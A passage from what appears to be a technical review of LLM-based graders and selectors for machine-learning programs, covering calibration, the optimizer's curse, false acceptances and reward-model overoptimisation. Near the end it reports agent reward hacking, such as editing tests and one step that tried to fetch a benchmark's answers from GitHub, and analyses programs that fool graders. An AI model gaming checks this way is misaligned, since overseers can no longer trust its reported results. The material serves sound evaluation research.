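ForeCritic probably also benefited from having seen all 26 tasks in training. It lost only 0.9 points when the data report was removed, whereas DeepSeek had gained 4.6 when the report was added. ForeCritic had probably learned from the training results which methods suit each dataset, so it no longer needed the report. On 91 pairs of programs from a different collection, ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of judgements and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 63.7%, but the sample is so small that the difference could be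 due to chance.

### Does it help to predict the run first?

Lee and colleagues' theorem that a selector gains no evidence by first predicting the run has a short proof. Let X be everything the selector reads, and let η_k be the true probability, given X, that program k wins. A selector that imagines the run writes out a prediction and then picks program k with some probability π_k. The proof assumes that, once X is fixed, the prediction has no further connection with the real result. This holds for any amount of reasoning, as long as the selector runs nothing. The chance of picking program k and being right is then π_k × η_k, and adding up over the programs gives

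accuracy = E[Σ π_k η_k] ≤ E[max η_k]

where E is the average over all the choices the selector faces. The left side is a weighted average of the η_k, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Suppose program A has a 70% chance of winning and B has 30%. A selector whose imagined runs favour A 80% of the time will be right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. One that always picks A will be right with probability 0.70, and no prediction can improve on that. The same argument works with average scores in place of winning.

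The theorem sets a limit for ideal selectors, but Lee and colleagues concede that a real model may get closer to that limit by predicting the run first. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 5.4 points in Zheng and colleagues' test, but raised Qwen3.5-9B's by only 0.3 in Lee and colleagues' test, which allowed at most 1,024 reasoning tokens. Training on real results raised Kev-9B's accuracy by 25 points. This is strong evidence for training but weaker evidence against predicting the run, because nobody has trained two models of the same size on the same runs, one to choose directly and one to predict first.

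Nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy, either. ForeCritic's 71.5% on new programs suggests that it is at least about that high for this corpus. The 79.4% on familiar programs is a less reliable lower bound, because the model had learned from some of the runs that decide the test labels.

Lee and colleagues also argue that predicting the run can do harm, because most of a log has nothing to do with the score. Their example reduces a log to one bit for success and ten bits of irrelevant detail. Program A succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its other bits is 1 with probability 0.1. Program B succeeds with probability 0.3, and each of its other bits is 1 with probability 0.9. If a crude model has to describe all eleven bits of a program with a single rate, the best fit is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.16 for A and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 = 0.85 for B. The model therefore always ranks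 B higher, though A is much more likely to succeed.

A language model doesn't have to use one rate for everything, and Ko and colleagues' tests suggest that the harm is small in practice. They trained one version of MLE-World to predict only the validation score and whether the program would write a submission file, and another to predict all four fields. When both gave a score, the narrower version was right 90.0% of the time and the full version 89.0%, a difference that means little because each version was trained only once, on about 50,000 programs. But the narrower version gave a score for only 77.0% of the programs that had one, compared with 89.5% for the full version. Adding the exception type and the score as separate fields also made the predicted log more accurate.

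The better reason to predict the full output is that an agent can use the prediction to write its next program. Ko and colleagues took 150 points from recorded agent runs and had a 9-billion-parameter model write four programs at each, then combine the four into a new one. When the model was given only the code, 37% of the new programs produced a valid submission, and they beat 14.0% of the human entries on average, counting invalid ones as zero. When it was also given MLE-World's predicted output, 49% were valid and the average rose to 20.6%. With real output from running all four programs, the average was no better, at 20.4%.

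The gain was less certain when the model revised one program repeatedly. The average was 10.4% with no feedback, 12.3% with the predicted fields but no log, and 15.3% with the log. Differences of that size could be due to chance. When picking one of the four programs, nearly all the benefit came from avoiding those predicted to fail, which raised the average from 10.9% to 16.4%. Ranking the rest by predicted score added only 0.7 points.

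These results are consistent with the theorem. MLE-World's predictions also come from the code, so the 9-billion-parameter model could in principle have found the same errors by reading it. But it missed many that a predictor trained on half a million runs could detect.

### New environments

ForeCritic and MLE-World both learned from results on the tasks they were tested on, and Lee and colleagues leave transfer to new tasks for later work. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested transfer without training a model in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026). They collected 2,653 results from language-model experiments that had used about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. The experiments come from nine environments, each with its own starting model, data and measure of success. Each result records a change to the starting code or settings, such as a different optimiser, and how much it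 helped. Claude Opus 5 then read past results in its prompt and predicted the gain from changes it hadn't seen.

Results from the same environment raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77 over five environments. For the harder test, Wang and colleagues used five environments that train small text models from scratch. They took each in turn as the target and supplied 244 results from the other four, removing the 71 changes to be predicted and any near-copies from those results. The error is in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The last column is for a simple statistical method that copies the gains of the most similar past changes.

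| Target | Correlation, no past results | Correlation, with past results | Error, no past results | Error, with past results | Correlation, copying similar changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.0111 | 0.0093 | 0.56 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.0079 | 0.0086 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.71 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0094 | 0.0082 | 0.28 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.0279 | 0.0270 | −0.17 |

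The ranking improved for all five targets, from 0.63 to 0.73 on average. Predictions of the size of the gains improved less, and they got slightly worse for OLMo3-190M. When the model had to choose three of 16 proposed changes, past results from other environments cut the average loss from missing the best one by about half, but they didn't help on Marin. The five environments are also similar, since all of them train text models of 100 to 190 million parameters and two train different sizes of the same model. Transfer from text models to image classification, for example, would be a much harder test.

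Copying past results isn't enough, as the Nanochat environment shows. Its starting code already used Muon, a recent optimiser that had helped in most of the other environments. For one variant of Muon, the copying method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, but the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Without any past results, Claude predicted that it would be worse by 0.035, presumably because it could see what the starting code already contained.

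Showing Claude past results improved its predictions far more than raising its reasoning effort. On OLMo3-100M, when Wang and colleagues raised Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest without showing it past results from the same environment, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65. With those results in the prompt, the correlation was 0.89 even at the lowest setting. Across 13 language models, the weakest one with past results (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest one without them (0.62).

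## Why do predictors overrate weak programs and underrate the best?

Predicted results usually vary less than measured ones, so poor programs get scores that are too high and outstanding programs get scores that are too low. Some of this compression is correct, because a predictor that can't distinguish an outstanding program from an ordinary one should score both near the average. The rest is miscalibration, but sorting errors by the true result doesn't show how much of the compression is of each kind.

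### Errors at each measured speed

Khan and colleagues study forecasters that sort GPU kernels into eight bins by speedup over a reference. Their error matrix for GPT-OSS-20B, before any training, shows what share of the kernels in each measured bin the model placed in each predicted bin. The model overestimated the speed of slow and moderate kernels and underestimated the speed of kernels more than four times as fast as the reference. Khan and colleagues suggest that the very fast kernels are hard to spot.

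Some of this pattern arises simply because the scale stops at bins 1 and 8. Any mistake about a kernel in bin 8 is an underestimate, and any mistake about a kernel in bin 1 is an overestimate. A model that picked bins at random would average 4.5 whatever the kernel's true bin, which is 3.5 bins too high for the slowest kernels and 3.5 too low for the fastest.

Khan and colleagues then trained the model with three different rewards. The first gave a point for naming the right bin and nothing otherwise. The other two added a bonus based on the whole forecast. One bonus was 1 minus the Brier score, which treats all wrong bins alike. The other was 1 minus the CRPS, which penalises probability less the closer it is to the right bin. The table's figures for the trained models come from applying the changes they report to the untrained model's figures.

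| Reward | ECE | Mean forecast error | Speedup recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.441 | 0.643 | 82.9% |
| Right bin | 0.410 | 0.761 | 81.6% |
| Right bin + CRPS | 0.416 | 0.743 | 81.8% |
| Right bin + Brier | 0.335 | 0.773 | 84.9% |

Training with any of the three rewards lowered ECE but raised forecast error. Repeated runs of the untrained model varied by only about 0.01 on either measure, so randomness in sampling the forecasts doesn't explain the larger errors. However, the results for each trained model come from a single training run, and a second run might have given different figures.

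A model can be right more often and still miss by more on average. Suppose a kernel has a 40% chance of being in bin 4, a 30% chance of bin 6 and a 30% chance of bin 7, and that kernels run at the central values of those bins, 0.84, 1.68 and 2.83. The average errors are then

naming bin 4: 0.3 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 1.99 = 0.85

naming bin 6: 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 1.15 = 0.68

Predicting bin 4 is correct more often, so a reward for choosing the right bin favours it, even though predicting bin 6 gives a smaller average error. ECE doesn't measure this difference in error because it counts every wrong bin the same.

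Khan and colleagues expected the CRPS reward to improve ranking more than the Brier reward, because it accounts for the order of the bins, and were surprised that it didn't. The size of the penalties may be part of the reason. A forecast that puts all its probability on a bin next to the right one loses a full point of bonus under the Brier score but only a seventh of a point under the CRPS. The CRPS reward therefore did little to discourage overconfident near misses, which ECE counts as misses.

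The rewards also affected whether large errors came with low confidence. Before training, the most confident forecasts missed the measured speedup by less than 0.5 on average, and the least confident by more than 2. Rewarding only the correct bin weakened this link and left the model confident in some badly wrong forecasts. Adding the Brier bonus made the link stronger than it had been before training.

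### Two averages that are easy to confuse

The error matrix groups kernels by their measured speed and shows what the model predicted for each group. Calibration requires the opposite grouping: take all the programs with a given prediction, run them, and average the results. If p is the prediction and q the true quality, the matrix is about E[p | q], the average prediction at a given quality. A predictor is calibrated if

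E[q | p] = p

Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a calibrated predictor has a correlation of 0.6 with it. (The predictions are also normally distributed.) For a calibrated predictor, the covariance of p and q equals the variance of p, so the correlation equals the standard deviation of p. That standard deviation is therefore 0.6 and the variance is 0.36, which gives

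E[p | q = 2] = 0.36 × 2 = 0.72

E[p | q = −2] = 0.36 × (−2) = −0.72

E[q | p = 0.72] = 0.72

Programs at +2 look badly underrated and programs at −2 badly overrated, yet programs predicted at 0.72 average 0.72. Both can be true because outstanding programs are rare. Only 2.3% of all programs reach +2, and about one in 18 of those predicted at 0.72 does. The predictor's score doesn't separate that program from the other 17, because all of them get 0.72. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *regression to the mean*.

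Dividing every prediction by 0.36 to remove the compression would make the predictions less accurate. Programs with a true score of +2 would then be predicted at 2 on average, but programs predicted at 2 would have an average true score of only 0.72. The mean squared error would rise from 0.64 to 1.78, which is worse than the 1.00 from predicting 0 for every program.

The same caution applies to *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (2026), which asked twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to predict the peak memory and run time of programs. For each model, it fitted a line to the predicted values against the measured ones, both on a logarithmic scale. The slopes were below 1, and some of those for memory were as low as 0.31 and 0.19. One fitted line was

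log₁₀(predicted bytes) = 0.71 × log₁₀(measured bytes) + 2.10

On this line, the prediction is about 87 kilobytes for a program that uses 10 kilobytes, and about 60 megabytes for one that uses 100 megabytes. If lower memory use is better, the predictor underrates the economical program and overrates the wasteful one. But a calibrated predictor with a correlation of 0.84 would also have a slope of 0.71.

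The paper also reports that every model consistently overestimated both quantities, citing the positive intercepts of the lines. An average overestimate would show miscalibration, but a positive intercept doesn't prove that there was an average overestimate, because a slope below 1 can also produce a positive intercept. On the line above, predicted and actual memory use are equal at about 17 megabytes. The line would be consistent with a calibrated predictor if the programs in the test averaged that much memory on the logarithmic scale. If they averaged less, the model overestimated on average.

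The average result for a given prediction also depends on which programs are in the test. Suppose a forecaster labels 60% of fast kernels and 10% of the others as fast. If half of all kernels are fast, 86% of those it labels fast actually are. If only 3% are fast, that falls to 16%. In Khan and colleagues' data, 3% of revisions at least doubled a kernel's speed. Their main test set has roughly equal numbers of kernels in all eight bins, so a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated on it could still be far too optimistic in a search.

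The two averages also appear in the work of Yang and colleagues, who correct a grader's scores during training by running some of the programs. Their correction uses isotonic regression to fit real scores from predicted ones, so it estimates the average real score for each prediction. Their proof that the correction removes bias instead takes the average prediction at each real score and maps it back to that score. In the normal example, the fitted correction would leave the predictions unchanged, while the map in the proof would divide them by 0.36. The correction and the map agree only if predictions at the same real score vary little. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the squared error left after correction was about as large as the spread of real scores within a group of attempts at the same task. With that much noise, the proof only weakly supports the correction they used.

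The paper reports only the grader's average error, though its pairs of predicted and real scores would show how the grader erred at each score level.

### What does cause miscalibration

Predictors may misjudge both the weakest and the best programs because they were trained on too few of them to learn what sets them apart, but the evidence that rarity matters most is weak. MLE-World, Ko and colleagues' predictor of terminal output, gave the right exception type for 83.7% of crashes, correctly predicted no exception for 95.6% of clean runs, and did worst on timeouts, the rarest of the three outcomes in its training data. But syntax errors were even rarer than timeouts, at about 4% of the training programs, and it identified all of them, while it recognised 78% of ValueErrors, which made up about 15%. How visible an outcome is in the code seems to matter more than how often it occurs. These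 figures are grouped by the true result, so they show where the predictor lacks information, not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

Leaving failed runs out of the data has a more predictable effect, which is to make forecasts too high. Khan and colleagues left failed kernels out of both training and testing, and none of the eight bins represents failure. Suppose a forecaster gives a group of kernels an expected speedup of 1.85, which is correct for those that work. If 30% of the group fail and count as zero, the true average is 0.7 × 1.85 = 1.30. The forecaster overrates every kernel that fails, and a calibration test made only of working kernels can't detect this. Ko and colleagues kept failed runs for a similar reason, but neither team measured how much miscalibration leaving them out would cause.

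A grader's prompt can have the same effect as missing failures. Yang and colleagues' grader uses separate checks for import errors, missing files, time limits and other faults. Its prompt states that most submissions run fine, that wrongly failing a working program is worse than missing an error, and that the grader should pass a program when in doubt. A broken program that passes the checks gets a quality score instead of being marked as a failure.

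This leniency makes practical sense, because if each of seven checks independently failed 5% of working programs by mistake, about 30% of working programs would fail at least one. But the claim that most submissions run fine may not hold for the small models that Yang and colleagues trained. In Ko and colleagues' training data, which included programs by the same two Qwen models, 59% of programs crashed or ran out of time.

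Coarse bins cause some error but probably explain little of the pattern in the matrix. *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) argues that turning quality scores into discrete levels leaves an error that a model predicting the number directly can avoid, assuming the model can be of unlimited size and the score is an exact function of the image. For kernels, bin 7 covers speedups from 2 to 4 and has a value of 2.83. If the kernels in it were spread evenly over that range, their average speedup would be 3, so predictions for them would be about 6% too low on average even if the model always chose the right bin. The same effect makes the values of the bins for speedups between 0.25 and 1 slightly too low, so it can't explain why the model overrated slow kernels.

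The top bin covers a wider range of speeds, so a kernel ten times as fast as the reference gets the same value as one 4.1 times as fast. That value is the bin's average speedup, so it is right on average but far too low for the fastest kernels.

A model may also avoid the ends of a scale even when it has the evidence to use them. The nearest evidence comes from yes-or-no verdicts, where most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested rejected less than a quarter of invalid feedback. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for speed predictions. Khan and colleagues may have encouraged caution in their prompt by calling the outer bins "severe slowdown" and "extreme speedup" and by saying that custom kernels rarely beat the vendor's libraries at standard operations. Researchers could test for this by timing all the kernels that a model puts in bin 7. If their average speedup were well above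 2.83, the model's predictions would be too cautious.

Indirect evidence suggests that some miscalibration comes from how the model states its confidence. The Brier reward cut ECE by about a quarter in 20 updates, which used at most 160 kernel comparisons in total. That seems too few to teach a model much about GPUs, but it may be enough to teach it to state lower confidence.

The choice of training target can also push large predictions down. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) studied models that predict the errors of other models. Some of these assessors learned to predict signed errors, and the researchers dropped the sign of each prediction to estimate the error's size. These assessors underestimated large errors. If a model is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, the best prediction of its signed error is 0, although the error's size is always 10. Predictors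 of speed could have a similar problem if they learn the logarithm of the speedup. For a kernel equally likely to have a speedup of 1 or 4, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 2, while the average speedup is 2.5.

### Why the top end matters most

An average error can hide poor predictions for the best programs. In the normal example, the calibrated predictor is off by 0.64 on average but by 1.28 for programs at +2. Always predicting 0 can't distinguish good programs from bad ones, yet its average error is 0.80, which doesn't look much worse.

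Khan and colleagues' average forecast error mostly reflects errors on fast kernels, so a model could overrate slow ones considerably without changing the average much. If their model predicts a speedup of 0.59 when the true speedup is 0.35, the error is 0.24. If it predicts 1.68 when the true speedup is 2.83, the error is 1.15, although both predictions are off by a factor of about 1.7.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of predicted questionnaire scores, addresses this problem by reporting error separately for different ranges of the true score. It also compares the errors at the extremes with those of a model given no text, which shows whether the predictor recognises extreme cases or mostly guesses near the middle. For code, researchers would also need to group programs by predicted score, because even a calibrated predictor has its largest errors at the extremes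 of the true score.

Researchers also have the least data for such a check on the best programs. Yang and colleagues start correcting scores once they have 200 pairs of predicted and real results. If 2.3% of programs are outstanding, only four or five of those pairs will involve one, and there may be even fewer early in training. Before training, their smaller agent beat only 7.3% of human entries on average in the held-out competitions, so at most about 8% of its attempts there can have beaten 90% of the entries.

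If compression affects all candidates equally, it doesn't change which program ranks first, but it matters when a search compares a prediction with a measured result. Suppose the best program found so far has a measured quality of 1.5 in the normal example. A new program with a true quality of 2 would get a prediction above 1.5 only about 5% of the time, so a search that ran only programs predicted to set a record would miss most of the real improvements. This happens even with a calibrated predictor. A program predicted at 0.72 still has a 16% chance of beating 1.5, and a search for a new best program needs that probability as well as the average. It can get the probability from a forecast spread over bins, like Khan and colleagues', but not from a single predicted score.

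## What happens when a search keeps the grader's favourites?

A search that keeps the program with the highest grade tends to keep one whose grade is too high. A program usually gets the top grade partly because it is good and partly because the grader's error happened to favour it, and that error doesn't affect how well the program runs. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

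If three options are equally good and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the highest estimate is 0.54 too high on average, and it belongs to the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, it is only 0.07 too high. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a faulty simulation in the original paper that had given 0.22 for the middle case. This overestimate, the optimizer's curse, is largest when the options are close in value, as they often are when a search compares small revisions of one program.

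### The best of 100 programs

If a program's grade is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the grader puts 75% of random pairs in the right order. ForeCritic, a pairwise selector by Lee and colleagues, is about as accurate. It was right on 71.5% of pairs of new programs and 79.4% of pairs overall.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. Grades have a variance of 2, so the highest of 100 grades averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the highest grade, and the program that received it has a quality of about 1.77. Running all 100 programs would have found one with a quality of about 2.51.

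| Programs graded | Winner's grade | Winner's quality | Best quality if all run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Selection is still well worth it here, since a program with a quality of 1.77 is better than 96% of programs. But the search would have to grade about 3,000 programs to do as well as it would by running 100.

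The grades are unbiased, because programs of a given quality get grades that average to that quality, but they are not calibrated, because programs with a grade of 3.55 have an average quality of 1.77. Halving every grade calibrates them and removes the disappointment, because the winner's grade then averages 1.77, the same as its quality. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Halving doesn't recover the lost quality, because it leaves the programs in the same order and the search keeps the same one.

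Adjusting the grades can change which program wins if some grades are noisier than others. If quality still has a variance of 1, the right multiplier is 1 / (1 + error variance). If the grader's errors have a variance of 3 on Rust programs and 1 on Python programs, a Rust grade of 2 shrinks to 0.5 and a Python grade of 1.5 shrinks to 0.75, so the Python program wins.

The search also needs a grader that ranks well within a single task. An AUC pooled over many tasks can overstate this ability, as it may for SWE-RM. Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a language-model judge of patches for SWE-bench Verified had an AUC of 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

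### When a few errors are very large

In the example, large errors are as rare as outstanding programs. Suppose instead that the errors follow a Laplace distribution with the same variance. Its density falls off as e^(−√2|x|), more slowly than the normal curve's e^(−x²/2), so very big errors are more common. Among programs with a very high grade s, the density of quality q is then proportional to

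e^(−q²/2) × e^(−√2(s − q))

As a function of q, this is a normal curve centred on √2. Programs with very high grades therefore have an average quality of about 1.41, however high the grade. A search that keeps the program with the top grade can't beat 1.41 on average, even with a million candidates. When the errors were normal, the same search reached 1.77 with a hundred candidates.

If the errors have even heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, adding candidates eventually lowers the winner's average quality back towards 0, because a very high grade almost always comes from a very large error. If instead quality has Laplace tails and the errors are normal, the winner's error levels off at 1.41 and its quality keeps rising.

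The damage comes sooner when a few programs fool the grader completely. Suppose that, in the normal example, 1% of programs contain something that earns a grade of 10 whatever their quality. With 25 candidates, there is a 78% chance that none of them fools the grader, and the winner's average quality is 1.08, close to the most this search can achieve. With 100 candidates, that chance falls to 37% and the average quality to 0.65. With 1,000, a program that fools the grader almost certainly wins, and the search does no better than picking at random. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when the grade keeps rising after the real quality has begun to fall.

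Calibration could help, but only if the correction can reorder programs, and temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't do that. Programs graded 10 have an average quality of 0, so the correct adjustment turns 10 into 0 and puts them below many others. The developer also has to find the programs that fool the grader, and a labelled sample of 200 programs would contain two of them on average.

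Iyengar proves a similar result for programs that are either correct or wrong. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the top-scored one is correct approaches the share of programs at the very top of the score range that are correct. A grader's average accuracy is a poor guide to that share. In Iyengar's forecasts for SWE-bench, replacing the measured tails of the scores with those of a normal distribution changed a prediction from 5 points too high to 7 points too low.

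On those SWE-bench patches, keeping the highest-scored attempt beat every fixed cut-off that Iyengar tried, for two to 16 attempts. Results on exam questions were mixed. Weaver is a system that combines many weak graders, and keeping the answer it scored highest gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, against about 81% for selection by judges. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, worse than the 46% to 49% from selection with a single judge call.

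Outright cheating seems to be rare under mild selection. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chose an agent's next step from several candidates. A judge then checked 2,300 passing attempts for reward hacking, such as editing the tests. It found 17 cases, at most three in any setting, and selection did not significantly increase the number. In one task, the selector picked a step that tried to reach the benchmark's GitHub repository, which probably contained the answer. The check covers only cheating that made the tests pass, not ordinary bad steps that the selector overrated.

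All the calculations above draw candidates from a fixed pool, but many searches build new candidates from earlier winners and so move away from the programs on which the grader was reliable. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor of brightness on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein, froze it, and used its scores to guide a search. As the search moved away from the training examples, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9. A search over programs could drift in the same way. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review, describes a related theoretical result for best-of-N selection. Under strict conditions, best-of-N selection can be optimal with the right N, but raising N further can lower the true reward.

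### Can more candidates make up for a weaker grader?

Lee and colleagues answer this with a Gaussian model like the one above. With K candidates, the winner's expected gain over an average program is

gain = ρ × σ × e_K

where ρ is the correlation between grade and quality, σ is the spread of quality, and e_K is the average highest value of K standard normal draws. A grader that orders a share a of pairs correctly has ρ = sin(π(a − ½)).

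A selector that is right on 61.5% of pairs, like the best prompted model in Zheng and colleagues' test, has a correlation of 0.35. One that is right on 79.4%, like ForeCritic, has a correlation of 0.80. With eight candidates, e_K is 1.42, so the better selector gains about 1.14σ. The weaker one needs 907 candidates, which give an e_K of 3.21, to gain as much.

That number depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. Most of the pairs used to measure ForeCritic's 79.4% accuracy include programs it had seen in training. At its 71.5% accuracy on new programs, the correlation is 0.62 and the weaker selector needs only about 100 candidates. Lee and colleagues also caution that real scores have a maximum, that a pairwise selector may not produce one consistent ranking, and that the value of extra candidates depends on the resources needed to generate them. Heavy-tailed errors would instead raise the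 number of candidates needed, and a weak grader that had them might never catch up.

A pairwise selector can also choose by knockout tournament, where its errors compound. If the best of eight programs wins each match with probability 0.794, it wins all three rounds with probability 0.794³ = 0.50. At 0.615 per match, the probability is 0.23, compared with 0.125 for a random pick. With 64 programs and six rounds, the two selectors keep the best program with probabilities 0.25 and 0.05. These are rough estimates, because the best program's chance against its actual opponents can differ from the selector's average accuracy.

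### A good and a poor selector inside three agents

Lee and colleagues tested ForeCritic inside three agents that search for machine-learning programs. In AIDE and ML-Master, which both search a tree of programs, the selector replaced every run except those of the final submission and its repairs. ForeAgent, from Zheng and colleagues, normally has a language model judge a batch of programs in a tournament and then runs the winner, so the selector replaced the judge. They also tested each agent with Jev, a general-purpose decision model that was right on 56.0% of pairs, not far above chance. The table gives averages over ten tasks from MLE-Dojo, a collection of machine-learning problems.

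| Agent | Original: score | Original: minutes | With Jev: score | With Jev: minutes | With ForeCritic: score | With ForeCritic: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 52.7 | 0.499 | 12.3 | 0.599 | 12.1 |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 61.9 | 0.484 | 14.0 | 0.609 | 8.3 |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 68.5 | 0.472 | 34.9 | 0.607 | 14.7 |

Jev lowered the mean score of all three agents. ForeCritic kept two agents' mean scores within 0.01 of the original and raised the third's, while cutting the time by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. This is what we would expect if a selector's accuracy matters, but the evidence is weak because each agent had one scored run per task in each configuration, and Lee and colleagues didn't test the differences for significance.

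The mean score is also hard to interpret because it averages each task's own metric. On three of the ten tasks a lower value is better, so a worse result there raises the mean. Lee and colleagues give no task-by-task results for the original agents or for Jev, so readers cannot correct for this. The times also depend on a few long tasks. One task took ForeAgent with ForeCritic 76 minutes, about half of its total for all ten.

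They argue that a selector that is often wrong misleads the search. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from the loss of the information that real runs provide, because no agent ran with a random selector. In the Gaussian model, a selector with 56% accuracy still does better than chance. The experiment also doesn't test heavy selection, since ForeCritic made 446 comparisons in 30 runs, or about 15 per run.

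### The ceiling set by false acceptances

Some searches keep sampling programs instead of ranking them, and stop when one passes a check, which may be a judge's verdict or a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit the success rate of these searches, however much computing power is available.

As before, let θ be the true pass rate, here for one model on one task, and let t and f be the check's true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates. Of the programs that pass the check, the share that are correct is

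ceiling = t × θ / (t × θ + f × (1 − θ))

Sampling more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. With θ = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%. Iyengar's exact formula multiplies the ceiling by the chance that at least one program passes, which gives a success rate of 43% after ten attempts and 49% after 20, though 20 attempts include a correct program 88% of the time. A stronger model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt would beat this one no matter how many attempts this one made.

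The ceiling is lowest on hard tasks, which need extra attempts most. With the same check, the ceiling is 90% for a task the model solves half the time and 8% for one it solves once in 100 attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts is often below ten if submitting a wrong program does harm. This can happen when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have θ = 0.5 and half have θ = 0.01, and that a correct submission earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and no submission earns 0. The average score is 0.16 with one attempt, 0.23 with three, 0.12 with ten, and slightly below zero with an unlimited number. The first few attempts mostly add correct submissions on the easy tasks, and later ones mostly add wrong submissions on the hard tasks.

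A check that rarely accepts wrong programs does little harm at first. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the false-acceptance rate, so with ten attempts and f = 0.001 the loss is at most one percentage point. This matches the results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems for which Iyengar ran 80,403 programs. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks, though on a few they accepted many.

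The false-acceptance rate depends on the model writing the programs as well as on the check. Iyengar used HumanEval's original tests as the check and the larger HumanEval+ test set as the ground truth. Across 17 models, the original tests accepted between 1.5% (for Vicuna-7B) and 31% (for GPT-4o) of the wrong programs, and the rate rose almost perfectly in step with the models' ability. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs fail only in unusual cases, which a small set of tests misses. A developer who switches to a better model therefore has to measure the check's false-acceptance rate again.

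How strict the check should be depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt per task on SWE-bench, dropping patches that the judge scored below 0.5 cut the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it threw away correct patches with nothing to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates the error rates from a small labelled sample, used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two and a stricter one for four or more.

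Adding judges raises the maximum success rate only if the judges make different mistakes. A majority vote helps when it raises the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate with 64 candidates by 4.8 points. Nobody has reported the same comparison for judges of code, which seem just as likely to share mistakes.

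## What happens when a model is trained on the grader's scores?

Training a policy on a grader's scores usually improves its real results at first. If training continues, the policy can start writing mostly programs that the grader overrates, so the scores keep rising while the real results stall or fall. How soon this happens varies widely. One policy collapsed after about 20 updates, while others were still much better than their untrained versions when training ended.

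### How training spreads the errors

Suppose again that 1% of programs contain something that fools the grader completely. Best-of-N selection leaves that share unchanged in the next batch, but training raises it. If each round of training doubles the odds that the policy writes such a program, they make up 56% of its output after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

The grader hasn't changed in the meantime, but a test on the original programs would now greatly understate its error rate.

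Lin and colleagues express the danger as an identity:

average real gain = average predicted gain − average overestimate

Training raises the gain that the grader predicts. It can do this by raising the real gain or by making the grader overestimate it more, and the reward is the same in both cases.

### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the size of this effect for written answers to instructions, not code. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked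 both the proxy score and the true score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. For each answer the new policy writes, take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the original. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. With d as its square root, the gain in true score, R, followed two formulas:

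best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

In each formula, α sets how fast the true score rises and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. The proxy's own score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

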